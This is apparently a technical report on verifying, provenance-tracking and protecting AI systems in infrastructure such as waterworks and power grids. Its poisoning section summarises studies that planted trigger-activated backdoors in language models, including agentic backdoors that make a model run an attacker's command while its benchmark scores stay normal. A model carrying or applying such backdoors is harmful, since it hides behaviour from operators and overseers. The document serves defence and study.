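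These networks were malicious by design. If the supplier is honest, a margin should usually be enough. For example, the operator could prove a limit of 4.4 mg/L when the plant needs 4.5. An operator who doesn't trust the supplier could insist on, and verify, a network that calculates in whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences.

### A case from the power grid

Grid operators must repeatedly find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading a line or letting a voltage go outside its limits. A neural network can estimate the answer thousands of times faster than conventional software. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced what they believed was the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems, and tested it on grids of up to 162 buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect).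 *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reported a speed-up of more than 100 times over a commercial solver.

Giraud and colleagues extended this work to grids of 57 to 793 buses, using networks with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. The verifier considered every combination of customer loads between 60 and 100 percent of nominal. For each limit, the team used a binary search to bound the worst violation, checking at each step whether the violation always stays below a given value. They also added these bounds to the training objective, so that training itself reduced the possible violations.

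The results are useful but do not guarantee that the networks stay within every limit. Giraud and colleagues describe all operational constraints as verified, meaning that they have a guaranteed upper bound on how far the network can violate each one. For the networks that predict generator settings, worst-case violations of generator power limits fell by at least 55 percent, and those of generator voltage limits fell to at most 10 percent of nominal voltage, and to zero on the 118-bus grid. Grid companies often allow voltage to deviate by only 5 or 10 percent, so exceeding the limit by another 10 would be serious. The upper bounds were higher than the worst violations in 5,000 test cases, as expected, because a test can miss the worst input and a verifier's bound can be too cautious.

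The design that was easier to verify was also less faithful to physics. Networks that predict only generator settings rely on a conventional solver to calculate the rest of the grid, which guarantees that supply and demand balance. Verifiers can't analyze the solver's repeated calculations, so the proofs cover only the generators. Networks that predict every voltage allow proofs about the whole grid but leave small imbalances. Verification is less advanced for other designs. According to *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), it is still limited for graph networks, whose structure can mirror the grid's.

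### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a network's output says nothing yet about the plant. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a programme for closing this gap. A system is "guaranteed safe" in this sense if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. At the waterworks, it would contain the pipe's delay, the mixing in the tank and a range for the chlorine demand.
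- A safety specification states precisely what must hold, such as a residual between 0.2 and 4 mg/L at all times.
- A verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a full proof or something weaker, such as a bound on the probability of failure.

The world model can be incomplete, but it needs to cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, be conservative. Tools for the third part already exist on a small scale. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to turn questions about a controlled system, such as whether it stays within a safe set, into a form that the competition's winner can process.

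The main objection is that a proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. One set of 80 competition questions concerns a controller that keeps a small drone stable. Two tools answered all of them, but the questions replace the equations of flight with a neural network that approximates them, so the proofs apply to the approximation. The delivery robot in the previous section had the same problem when it left the simulator. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. Yu discusses models that AI systems use to plan, but the warning applies equally to models that engineers use in proofs.

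Defenders can answer that a cautious model tolerates some error. At the waterworks, a fixed dose of 4.5 mg/L keeps the residual within its limits for any demand from 0.5 to 4.3 mg/L, and the highest recorded demand is only 2.5 mg/L. But on an ordinary day that dose would leave a residual of 3.0 mg/L, three times the usual level. If the engineers allow for demands above 4.3 mg/L, no fixed dose satisfies the specification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) instead proposes learning world models whose error can be measured and refining them during use. That seems promising for gradual changes, but it would help less with the first major flood, because nobody has measured the model's error in such water.

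The objection is a reason to distrust the word "guaranteed", but not a reason to prefer testing to proof. Test results also depend on assumptions about future conditions, and these are often unstated. In a proof, the assumptions are at least written down, so the operator can monitor them. If the proof assumes a demand of no more than 2.5 mg/L, staff can estimate the demand from the dose and an independent analyser, and act when it reaches 2.3 mg/L.

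### Writing the specification

Even with a perfect world model, someone still has to define "safe". The chlorine range of 0.2 to 4 mg/L does not cover the harmful by-products that chlorine can form with organic matter. In muddy water, a model could stay within this range while adding a large dose of chlorine that creates more by-products. Engineers can add a limit for by-products, but only if they think of it, and the world model must then also include the chemistry that produces them.

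People who write specifications can also be tempted to choose whatever is easy to prove. One set of competition questions is about whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Even a correct proof of this would reassure few people about a robot that moves around a room. Specifications are harder to write for language models, since nobody has a formula for harmless advice. The competition's text classifier has 128 hidden neurons and works on numbers that a language model has produced from each sentence. The proofs cover the classifier but not the language model.

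### What a proof would add at the waterworks

If the dosing model is about as small as an ACAS Xu network, a verifier could probably check simple properties of it in minutes. The operator could repeat the check for each new version, whereas a record of failure-free operation would have to start again from zero. A proof that the dose never exceeds 4.5 mg/L would also rule out an overdose triggered by a one-in-a-billion combination of readings, even if somebody had planted that trigger on purpose.

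A fixed limit doesn't need a verifier, though, because a line of code can cap the dose at 4.5 mg/L. Verification is more useful for properties that compare several inputs, such as "the dose never falls when the water gets cloudier and nothing else changes", which an engineer can't enforce by capping a single output. This property is still weak, because a model that always chose 2.5 mg/L would satisfy it but would underdose the water after the storm.

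For the storm, it would be more useful to check that the dose is always at least 2.7 mg/L when the river is very cloudy. The verifier would find a counterexample months before the bad weather, provided that an engineer knew to check this property. Verification would not help with the falsified analyser, because the network may be behaving exactly as the engineers proved it would when the false reading of 3 mg/L makes it cut the dose.

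The safety controller is usually easier to prove safe. Because its dose is fixed, the proof consists of the two subtractions in the previous section, and the monitor that decides when to switch needs only a little more algebra. An engineer can check all of it on paper, without trusting a verifier. This proof avoids the difficulty of analysing the network, but it still depends on the world model's assumptions about demand and mixing.

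This advantage shrinks when the plant has no simple fallback. A safety controller for a power grid has to keep many voltages and frequencies within limits, and engineers sometimes use a neural network to describe the safe states. *Power System CBFs* (2026) cites one such design whose safety function researchers had checked only by experiment. It also cites a formal analysis of a standard 30-bus test grid that did not need to simplify the model. National grids have thousands of buses, so for now their operators would probably have to prove the fallback safe one region at a time, with cautious assumptions about how neighbouring regions behave.

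## Protecting training data and models from tampering

An engineer who has tested the dosing model, or proved properties of it, still needs to know that the same model is deployed at the pump and that its training records described the real river. Hashes and signatures can confirm most of the first but only a small part of the second.

### From a sensor reading to an installed model

Someone could tamper with training data or a model at any stage from measurement to installation. At a waterworks, for example, the outlet analyser measures the disinfectant residual and the historian stores the reading. An engineer later exports twenty years of readings as a training set, a computer trains a model on them, and a technician loads the model into the dosing zone.

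A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing 1.02 to 1.03 in one row of a data file produces a completely different hash. An intruder who replaces a file can also replace a hash stored beside it, so a digital signature adds a secret key. The signer uses this key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Anyone who steals the secret key can also sign, so operators usually keep it in a device that never releases it.

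A provenance record shows where data or a model came from and who changed it. One common form is a log in which every entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks all the later links. A build record is a signed statement of which data, code and settings went into a training run and which model file came out. An AI bill of materials is the supplier's list of everything in the product, including datasets, software libraries and any older model the product was built from.

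| Stage | Record | What a successful check proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading leaves the analyser | Device signature | This device sent this value | A dirty probe or a bad calibration |
| Reading enters the historian | Hash-linked log | Nobody has altered or removed the entry since | Someone falsified the value before it arrived |
| Engineer exports the training set | Hash and signature | Training starts from the file the engineer approved | The engineer approved poisoned records |
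| Computer trains the model | Build record | The training computer reported these ingredients | An intruder on that computer wrote a false report |
| Supplier or engineer releases the model | Model signature | The key's holder released this exact file | The model learned a harmful pattern |
| Technician installs the update | Signature check and bill of materials | The file is a genuine release with these listed parts | The list is incomplete, or the release is an old one with a known fault |

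The NSA's *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from May 2025, covers the data stages well. The agencies recommend hashes, an append-only ledger of changes, and a signature from each person who revises a dataset. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the operator should abort the run and audit the database. The agencies also recommend quantum-resistant signatures, which makes sense for equipment that may stay in service for decades.

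Their advice on the model stages is less detailed. They tell operators to verify that models are legitimate, but give no procedure for signing a model file and don't mention build records or AI bills of materials. Thapa and colleagues do list AI bills of materials among the defensive priorities for AI in infrastructure.

A build record is easier to trust if somebody can repeat the training. If engineers fix the order of the data and the random starting values, a second team with the same hardware and software should get a file with the same hash. Repeating the training takes little computing for a model as small as the dosing model, but no water company could do it for a large language model.

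### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but not that its contents were sound at the time. If an intruder alters data in the historian in March and an engineer signs the export in April, the poisoned export will still pass signature verification.

Signed records can also be wrong even when no intruder is involved. If the outlet analyser reads 0.4 mg/L too high all winter, the chlorine demand in the training data is 0.4 mg/L too low. After a technician repairs the analyser, a model that learned from those records will underdose by 0.4 mg/L on similar days. The residual will be 0.6 mg/L instead of 1.0 mg/L, which uses up half the margin above the lower limit.

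Provenance records are more useful against employees who have permission to correct readings. The agencies recommend storing every lasting change as a new entry, which keeps the original value alongside the correction. An auditor who looks for patterns can then notice, for example, that one technician's corrections all fall on cold nights with low flow.

### Experiments with poisoned data

The best-known evidence on how much poisoned data an attacker needs comes from a study of language models. The AI company Anthropic published it in October 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during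 training). They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger was a certain phrase, and the behaviour was harmless, since the model only wrote gibberish.

In tests on language models of different sizes, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

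The result weakens the NSA guidance's recommendation to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when these are few. When Souly and colleagues trained a finished model further, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. In another of their experiments, clean training after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor, so extra clean data may help more when added at the end than when mixed in with the poisoned samples.

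Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Attackers still have to get their documents into the training data, which Anthropic regards as their main difficulty.

In follow-up work, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made models of up to 4 billion parameters run a command of the attacker's choice. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the initial training text and kept all later training clean. With the more effective kind of trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93 percent of test requests, compared with 13 percent for the smallest. After the initial training, scores on ordinary capability tests were within about a point of an unpoisoned model's,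 so a buyer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

That dose is about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the roughly 420,000 in 250 documents. At a dose of about 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still sometimes succeeded. The work of Hu and colleagues therefore makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a few hundred documents can reliably produce dangerous behaviour, but it is not evidence that they do.

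Whether larger models are more vulnerable is also unsettled. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that poisoned text made models favour one named entity over another. After further training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 percent. Both findings could be right, because a preference and a command are different behaviours.

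There is less evidence on models like the one at the waterworks. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) inserted backdoors into models that forecast the output of small generators on a local power network. They report that the false forecasts disrupted three kinds of operating decision. They also show that the size of a forecast error is a poor measure of the damage it causes, which is a reason to test what the plant would do with a forecast as well as the forecast's accuracy.

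Attacks of this kind usually need both poisoned old readings and a trigger in the live ones. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for forecasting models, criticises one published attack for assuming control over every input variable, when these normally come from several sources. That criticism is fair for live data, but the historian gathers all the old readings in one place, and the trigger can be something that happens anyway, such as a cold night with low flow at the waterworks. Hu and colleagues got their strongest results with triggers that occur naturally where the victim works.

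None of this shows how many bad records would compromise a small dosing model. At the waterworks, 250 five-minute records cover about 21 hours, but it would be a mistake to treat 250 as a threshold.

The agencies consider gradual changes more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be poisoning. This rule is reasonable for deciding what to investigate first, but it is a poor reason to close an investigation. A storm can cause an abrupt change without any attack, while an attacker could alter just a few records a week, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until its trigger appears.

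### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that doesn't depend on finding the poisoned data. The defender divides the training examples into slices, using a fixed rule that assigns each example based only on its own content, then trains a separate model on each slice and takes a vote of their predictions. Adding or removing one example changes only one slice, so it can change at most one vote, however cleverly the attacker designed the example.

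Say that 500 models vote on whether to raise the chlorine dose, and the result is 320 to 180 in favour. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one vote for raising into a vote against, which narrows the gap of 140 by two. After 70 examples the vote stands at 250 to 250. The general rule is

examples withstood = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if the winner also wins ties and 1 if it loses them. Engineers have to fix the tie rule in advance. The decision to raise the dose therefore withstands 70 added or removed examples if ties go to raising, and 69 if they don't. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in a different slice, so the decision withstands only 35 or 34 altered records.

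Because a dose is a number rather than a yes or no, the plant could use the median of the 500 models' proposed doses. Changing one model's proposal moves the median by at most one place in the ranking, so the counting is much the same.

The cost is accuracy, because each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of images:

| Training images | Slices | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned images that half of the test images withstand |
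|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so more slices increased the protection with little loss of accuracy. On the harder tasks, more slices reduced both accuracy and the guarantee. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar loss for models that learn from networks of connected points. When the connections were divided into more than about 30 slices, the vote was less accurate than a simple model.

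The loss of accuracy is much smaller if only the labels (the right answers in the training data) are in doubt. Every model can then learn from all the unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. For the photographs, Levine and Feizi reached 90.3 percent accuracy with 250 slices, and the classifications of half the test images withstood 124 false labels. A waterworks that trusts its river readings and doubts only its chlorine analyser is in a comparable position.

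There may be no general method much better than partition and vote. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), it comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible.

As a rule of thumb, Wang and Feizi propose in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) that the number of slices should be the amount of data divided by the amount one model needs. If a dosing model needs two years of records to cover enough storms and seasons, twenty years of records allow ten slices, far fewer than 500. With ten slices, the vote withstands four or five corrupted slices at best.

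The guarantee depends heavily on how the operator divides the data into slices. If individual readings are scattered across the slices, one winter with a faulty analyser spreads about 26,000 wrong records across all ten, and the guarantee gives no protection. If each slice is a block of two consecutive years, the same winter corrupts one vote in ten. An intruder who edits every January for twenty years still defeats the scheme, and models trained on data from before a change of filters may vote wrongly even without tampering. Where long instrument faults are a concern, blocks of time seem the better choice.

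Computing is a smaller obstacle. Wang and Feizi made each model narrower as the number of slices grew, and trained 16 models in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. Running all 16 took roughly six to eight times as long as running the full-sized model. The dosing model makes one decision every five minutes, so the delay would not matter.

The computation needed to run the voting method matters more for language models, which would have to vote on every word. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to text and to the commands that AI agents send to other software. In practical tests, it cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent, though the paper acknowledges that running it takes substantial computation.

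The NSA's guidance also recommends combining several distinct models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. The agencies don't ask for each model to be trained on a separate slice of the data. Without that separation there is no guarantee, because one poisoned record can reach every model. Even the full method guarantees only that a limited amount of poisoned data did not change the answer, which can still be wrong. For example, if none of the 500 models was trained on data from a flood, they may all agree on a dose that is too low.

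### Comparing the records with the real plant

Checks on the physical plant can find wrong readings that carry valid signatures. The waterworks could compare its recorded doses with the chlorine it bought. If it treats 10 million litres a day at 2.5 mg/L, it uses 25 kg of chlorine a day, or 2,250 kg in a 90-day winter. If someone has changed all the recorded doses to 1.6 mg/L, the records account for only 1,440 kg. To hide the difference, the intruder would also have to change the supplier's invoices.

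This check is too coarse to detect a narrow attack. Changing the doses for eight hours on each of ten cold nights, when the flow is half the usual rate, shifts the total by about 15 kg. That is less than 1 percent of the winter's use, and a delivery scale might be off by that much.

Hand samples can test the chlorine residual directly. Samples taken at nine every morning never cover a winter night, so staff should also take some at random times. By the 3/λ rule, 300 random samples that all match the historian support a claim that fewer than 1 percent of its records are wrong. Ten poisoned nights in twenty years are a far smaller share than that, so the operator also has to deliberately choose some of the conditions to sample.

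A trusted reference dataset serves this purpose. Laboratory staff can cool river water to 2°C, add a known dose of chlorine, wait as long as the water would spend in the tank at low flow, and measure the chlorine left. They can do the same with muddy water from the last storm. The results should be stored where nobody with access to the historian can edit them, and engineers should never train models on them. Each new model must then produce a suitable dose for every case in the set. This test would expose the poisoned cold-night pattern if the set included cold nights.

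The agencies recommend cross-verification and separate data for training and evaluation, but they don't describe comparisons with physical measurements such as these. They also suggest using software to remove statistically unusual records before training. In a plant, this can remove records of storms, and a model trained without them will fail in the next storm. It would be safer to check unusual records with the laboratory and delete only those found to be false.

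### Screening suppliers and updates

Many operators will buy a model instead of training one. The agencies advise them to consider demanding a formal certificate that the supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, an honest supplier can sign it without checking thoroughly, which limits its value. The agencies add that suppliers would ideally also describe how they filter their data and provide test results. This information is more useful than the certificate because buyers can compare it across suppliers.

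Web data needs particular care because some large collections are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace its content. The agencies estimate that gaining enough control to poison one such collection could cost as little as $60. Hashing works well against this because the person who compiled the list can store a hash of the original content, and buyers of the collection can discard whatever no longer matches. The agencies advise operators who cannot check web data not to use it for now.

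Screening a model update requires testing its behavior as well as checking its signature. The operator can run the old and new models side by side on the reference dataset and a year of stored readings, and ask an engineer to explain every dose that differs by more than a set threshold, such as 0.3 mg/L. The new version can then spend a few weeks proposing doses without controlling the pump. For a small neural network, a formal verification tool can also check whether the new version satisfies the properties proved for the old one.

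The installer should refuse old releases as well as forged ones. An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so an intruder could reinstall it without forging a signature. Staff still need to be able to restore the previous version when an update goes wrong, so the installer should allow this, but only with a second person's approval.

### One model at many plants

Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run a system, from data and labels to cloud providers and update channels. They warn that a compromise in this chain can create a common cause of failure at otherwise unrelated organisations.

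Suppose 200 towns each have a 1 percent chance a year that their dosing model fails badly. If the towns use unrelated models, about two fail in a typical year, and neighbours can lend them staff and tankers. If all 200 use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the long-run average is still two failures a year, but they all happen together in about one year out of a hundred, when no neighbour can help. A supplier's figure for reliability per plant would be the same in both cases.

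Sharing a model also has advantages. A shared model accumulates operating experience 200 times as fast, and when one town discovers a fault, the others can guard against it. Small utilities may have no alternative, since they can't afford to build their own.

Buying from two suppliers reduces the risk only if their products are different. Both may be built on the same published forecasting model or trained on the same public dataset, and a buyer can't tell from the brand names. Revealing these shared components is probably the best use of an AI bill of materials. A regulator that collected the lists could find out how many towns depend on one component, and whom to contact if it turns out to be bad. The agencies warn that compromised data can pass from one model to others built on it, but their measures are for individual organisations, and they don't suggest counting how many operators share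 a model.

Suppliers can also release updates in stages. If ten of the 200 towns receive a new version a month before the others, an obvious fault will affect only those ten. The first group should include plants that treat different kinds of water, because a trial at ten plants on the same clear lake would reveal little. A month is too short to reveal some faults. A model that underdoses on cold nights would pass a June trial at all ten plants, and the other 190 would have installed it by the first frost.

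## Keeping operational data confidential when outside firms run the AI

The waterworks set the lowest confidentiality target for its dosing zone because a single chlorine reading needs little secrecy. Twenty years of readings, the plant drawings and a model trained on both need more protection, especially if the operator rents its AI from a supplier or cloud company whose staff and computers handle them.

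### What an attacker learns

Engineering drawings show an attacker how the plant's protection works, including which false readings would not trigger an automatic shutdown. CISA and its partners note that such data has lasting value. Pipes and control logic rarely change, so a stolen diagram may still be accurate years later.

Individual process readings soon lose their value, but a long series reveals how the plant behaves. If the dose increases at noon and the outlet residual starts to rise at 12:10, anyone with both sets of readings can work out the pipe's ten-minute delay. Gaps in the record show when staff calibrate the analyser. The agencies also warn that a model trained on such readings may retain them in statistical form long after they would otherwise have stopped being useful.

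Anyone allowed to query a hosted model can also find its mistakes. The dosing model has four inputs, so trying 20 values of each takes 160,000 queries. At a thousand queries a second, an attacker would have a rough map of every dose in under three minutes, including doses that are too low for muddy water. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes a related attack in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers, then studies the copy in private. Limiting the query rate is a simple defence, because the plant needs only one answer every five minutes. At that rate, the 160,000 queries would take 18 months.

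Baseline controls encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing with it. The user's input, the model's output and the model itself then sit unencrypted in the host's memory, according to Asad and Grunseid (2026) in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Anyone who controls the host's operating system, or the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer among several customers), can read all of it. Guo and Tomlinson add that if the host doesn't clear a graphics processor's memory after a job, the next customer may find remnants of the data.

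Contracts offer some protection. CISA and its partners advise operators to specify where a vendor stores their data, how it is transmitted and whether the vendor may train on it. They also note that a foreign company may have to obey its own government's orders, whatever the contract says. Four techniques are meant to make the data unreadable to the outside firm or to keep most of it at the plant.

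### Confidential computing with remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor's memory that the host's own operating system cannot read. The data inside is encrypted whenever it leaves the processor chip. Using such environments to protect data during processing is called confidential computing. Remote attestation lets the customer check the environment before sending anything secret:

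1. The operator sends the host a fresh random number, so that the host cannot replay an old report.
2. The processor hashes the software loaded into the protected area and signs the hash, together with the random number, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The operator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it approved.
4. If both are right, the operator sends the key that decrypts its data inside the protected area.

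The operator sends encrypted readings and receives an encrypted dose or answer. The operator no longer has to trust the host's administrators, but still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software inside the protected area. Attestation proves which program is running, but not whether its doses are right. The manufacturer's part is also hard to check. In their study of Nvidia's version, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) describe proprietary components and undocumented functions.

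The slowdown depends heavily on the set-up. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured it on Intel server processors and Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, and Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200.

| Hardware and task | Source | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor running a language model | Chrapek and colleagues | 5 to 11% |
| Two linked Intel processors running a language model | Chrapek and colleagues | 12 to 24% |
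| H100 running a language model | Chrapek and colleagues | 4 to 8% |
| B200s running a language model, well configured | Asad and Grunseid | 1 to 3% |
| One B200 with unmodified software | Asad and Grunseid | 35 to 39% |
| Eight B200s training a model | Asad and Grunseid | 10 to 13% |

Most of the gap between 1 and 39 percent comes from software. Confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to every instruction the main processor sends to the B200. In a test program that sent 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long as without protection. Bundling the instructions into one package cut that to 1.04 times. A buyer should therefore ask which software version a supplier used to measure its figure. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and probably have an interest in low numbers, though they publish high ones too. They measured only speed and assumed the hardware was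 secure.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

Attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2025 give good reason not to assume that secure enclaves keep data confidential. In one, TEE.fail, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The parts cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The attacker also has to compromise the core of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Two earlier attacks that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, used similar devices on an older type of memory.

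The weakness is that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. An observer can't read the encrypted data, but can notice when it repeats and gradually infer secrets from the pattern, including the keys that sign attestation reports. With a stolen key, an attacker can run a customer's workload on an unprotected machine and still send a report that passes every check. The researchers showed that the attack also defeats the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on a protected area in the main processor.

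Intel said in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that AMD took the same position, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) explains that a real fix requires a redesigned encryption engine inside the processor. Intel once sold consumer chips whose encryption varied with every write, which resisted this class of attack, but it discontinued the feature partly because it was slow.

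Sakurai, who works for the confidential-computing company Acompany, proposes also checking who manages the machine. The organisation that runs the servers signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the customer compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report. This prevents an attacker from passing off a machine in a garage as one in a guarded data centre. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

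This does not protect against a dishonest technician inside the data centre, a case that Sakurai leaves out of scope. Customers who adopted confidential computing to avoid trusting the host must therefore still trust its physical security. Confidential computing is still useful, because far fewer people can open a server unobserved than can log in to it as an administrator.

Physical security does not prevent attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates such an attack on AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP protection, extracting the root secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. An operator could reasonably refuse attestation reports from that generation. Researchers who build on attestation often adopt the manufacturers' assumptions. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large generative models, assumes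 that the processor hardware is secure and excludes physical attacks.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the records in one place. A coordinator sends the current model to each plant. Each plant trains it briefly on its own records and returns only the changed model, and the coordinator averages the results:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the version from plant k, nₖ is the number of records it used, and n is the total. If a plant with 20 years of records sets one of the model's numbers to 0.8 and a plant with 5 years sets it to 0.3, the shared model gets 0.7. The process repeats until the model stops improving.

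The raw readings never leave the plant, but the model updates can reveal them. When a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant learns from one record, each weight changes in proportion to the prediction error times that input, and the constant changes in proportion to the error alone. If the cloudiness weight changes by 6.0 and the constant by 0.3, dividing the first by the second gives the exact cloudiness reading, 20. Averaging over many records makes recovering readings harder, but researchers have also reconstructed training examples from the updates of neural networks.

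The plants therefore have to trust the coordinator or hide their updates from it. In secure aggregation, each pair of plants agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers cancel in the sum, so the coordinator learns the average without seeing any individual update. However, the coordinator also can't inspect individual updates for poisoning, which any participant could attempt.

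Sending updates for a model as small as the dosing model takes very little bandwidth. If it has 13,000 parameters of four bytes each, an update is 52 kilobytes. An update for a language model with 7 billion parameters of two bytes each would be at least 14 gigabytes. The larger burden for small utilities is that every plant needs a computer that can train the model and someone to maintain it. Federated learning also protects data only during training. If a plant later sends live readings to a hosted copy of the model, the host can read them.

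### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about one record from a published result. Let M be a procedure that computes the result with some deliberate randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With a small ε, changing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. The term δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the e^ε limit, and is usually far below one divided by the number of records.

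Suppose the waterworks wants to tell its pump vendor how many days it ran on the backup pump last year. The true count is 40. Changing one day's record changes the count by at most one, so the waterworks can add random noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with a scale of 1/ε, which makes δ zero. With ε = 0.5, the noise adds or subtracts no more than six days about 95 percent of the time, and the vendor might receive 43.

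If an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the backup pump ran on 14 March, seeing the published figure can multiply the odds by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises the probability to no more than 62 percent. This limit holds even if the outsider already knows the record of every other day.

The protection weakens quickly for facts that span several records. For an outage of ten days, ε is effectively 5, and the outsider's confidence could rise from 50 to more than 99 percent. A network diagram spans all the records. Every reading in the historian reflects the same pipes, single dosing pump and ten-minute delay, so hiding any one day does not conceal them. Repeated releases also weaken the protection, and 52 weekly figures at ε = 0.5 each give a total of 26, which is almost no guarantee. Differential privacy is better suited to household water use, where the secret is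 one customer's consumption.

Whoever adds the noise sees the original data, so the operator has to trust them. The plant can add the noise itself before sending any data, but protecting each reading separately takes more noise than protecting one total. The main drawback is lower accuracy. To train a model this way, engineers limit the influence of each record and add noise to every update, which tends to make the model less accurate on rare events, such as the storms for which the waterworks has few records.

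### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a host compute on data it cannot decrypt. The plant encrypts its readings, and the host runs the model on the encrypted numbers and returns the encrypted result to the plant, which has the only key. To keep the data secret, the plant has to trust the encryption method and its own handling of the key, but not the host's hardware or staff.

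Chrapek and colleagues estimate that homomorphic encryption takes up to 10,000 times as much computation as ordinary processing, with simple image recognition taking minutes, and consider it impractical for language models. The dosing model is a more favourable case because the plant has five minutes for each decision. If a decision normally takes a millisecond, a 10,000-fold slowdown makes it ten seconds. But Chrapek and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption doesn't protect integrity. A dishonest or faulty host could run a different calculation and return an encrypted but wrong dose, which is worse than a leak when equipment acts on the result.

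Secure multiparty computation divides data among several computers so that none of them can read it. Suppose three towns want to know their total spare chlorine without revealing their individual stocks. Each town splits its figure into three random-looking shares that add up to that figure when only the last four digits of any sum are kept. It then sends one share to each of three servers.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum (last four digits) |
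|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 4,210 | 7,305 | 9,385 | 900 kg |
| Town B | 2,118 | 5,046 | 3,236 | 400 kg |
| Town C | 8,777 | 1,402 | 471 | 650 kg |
| Server's published total | 5,105 | 3,753 | 3,092 | 1,950 kg |

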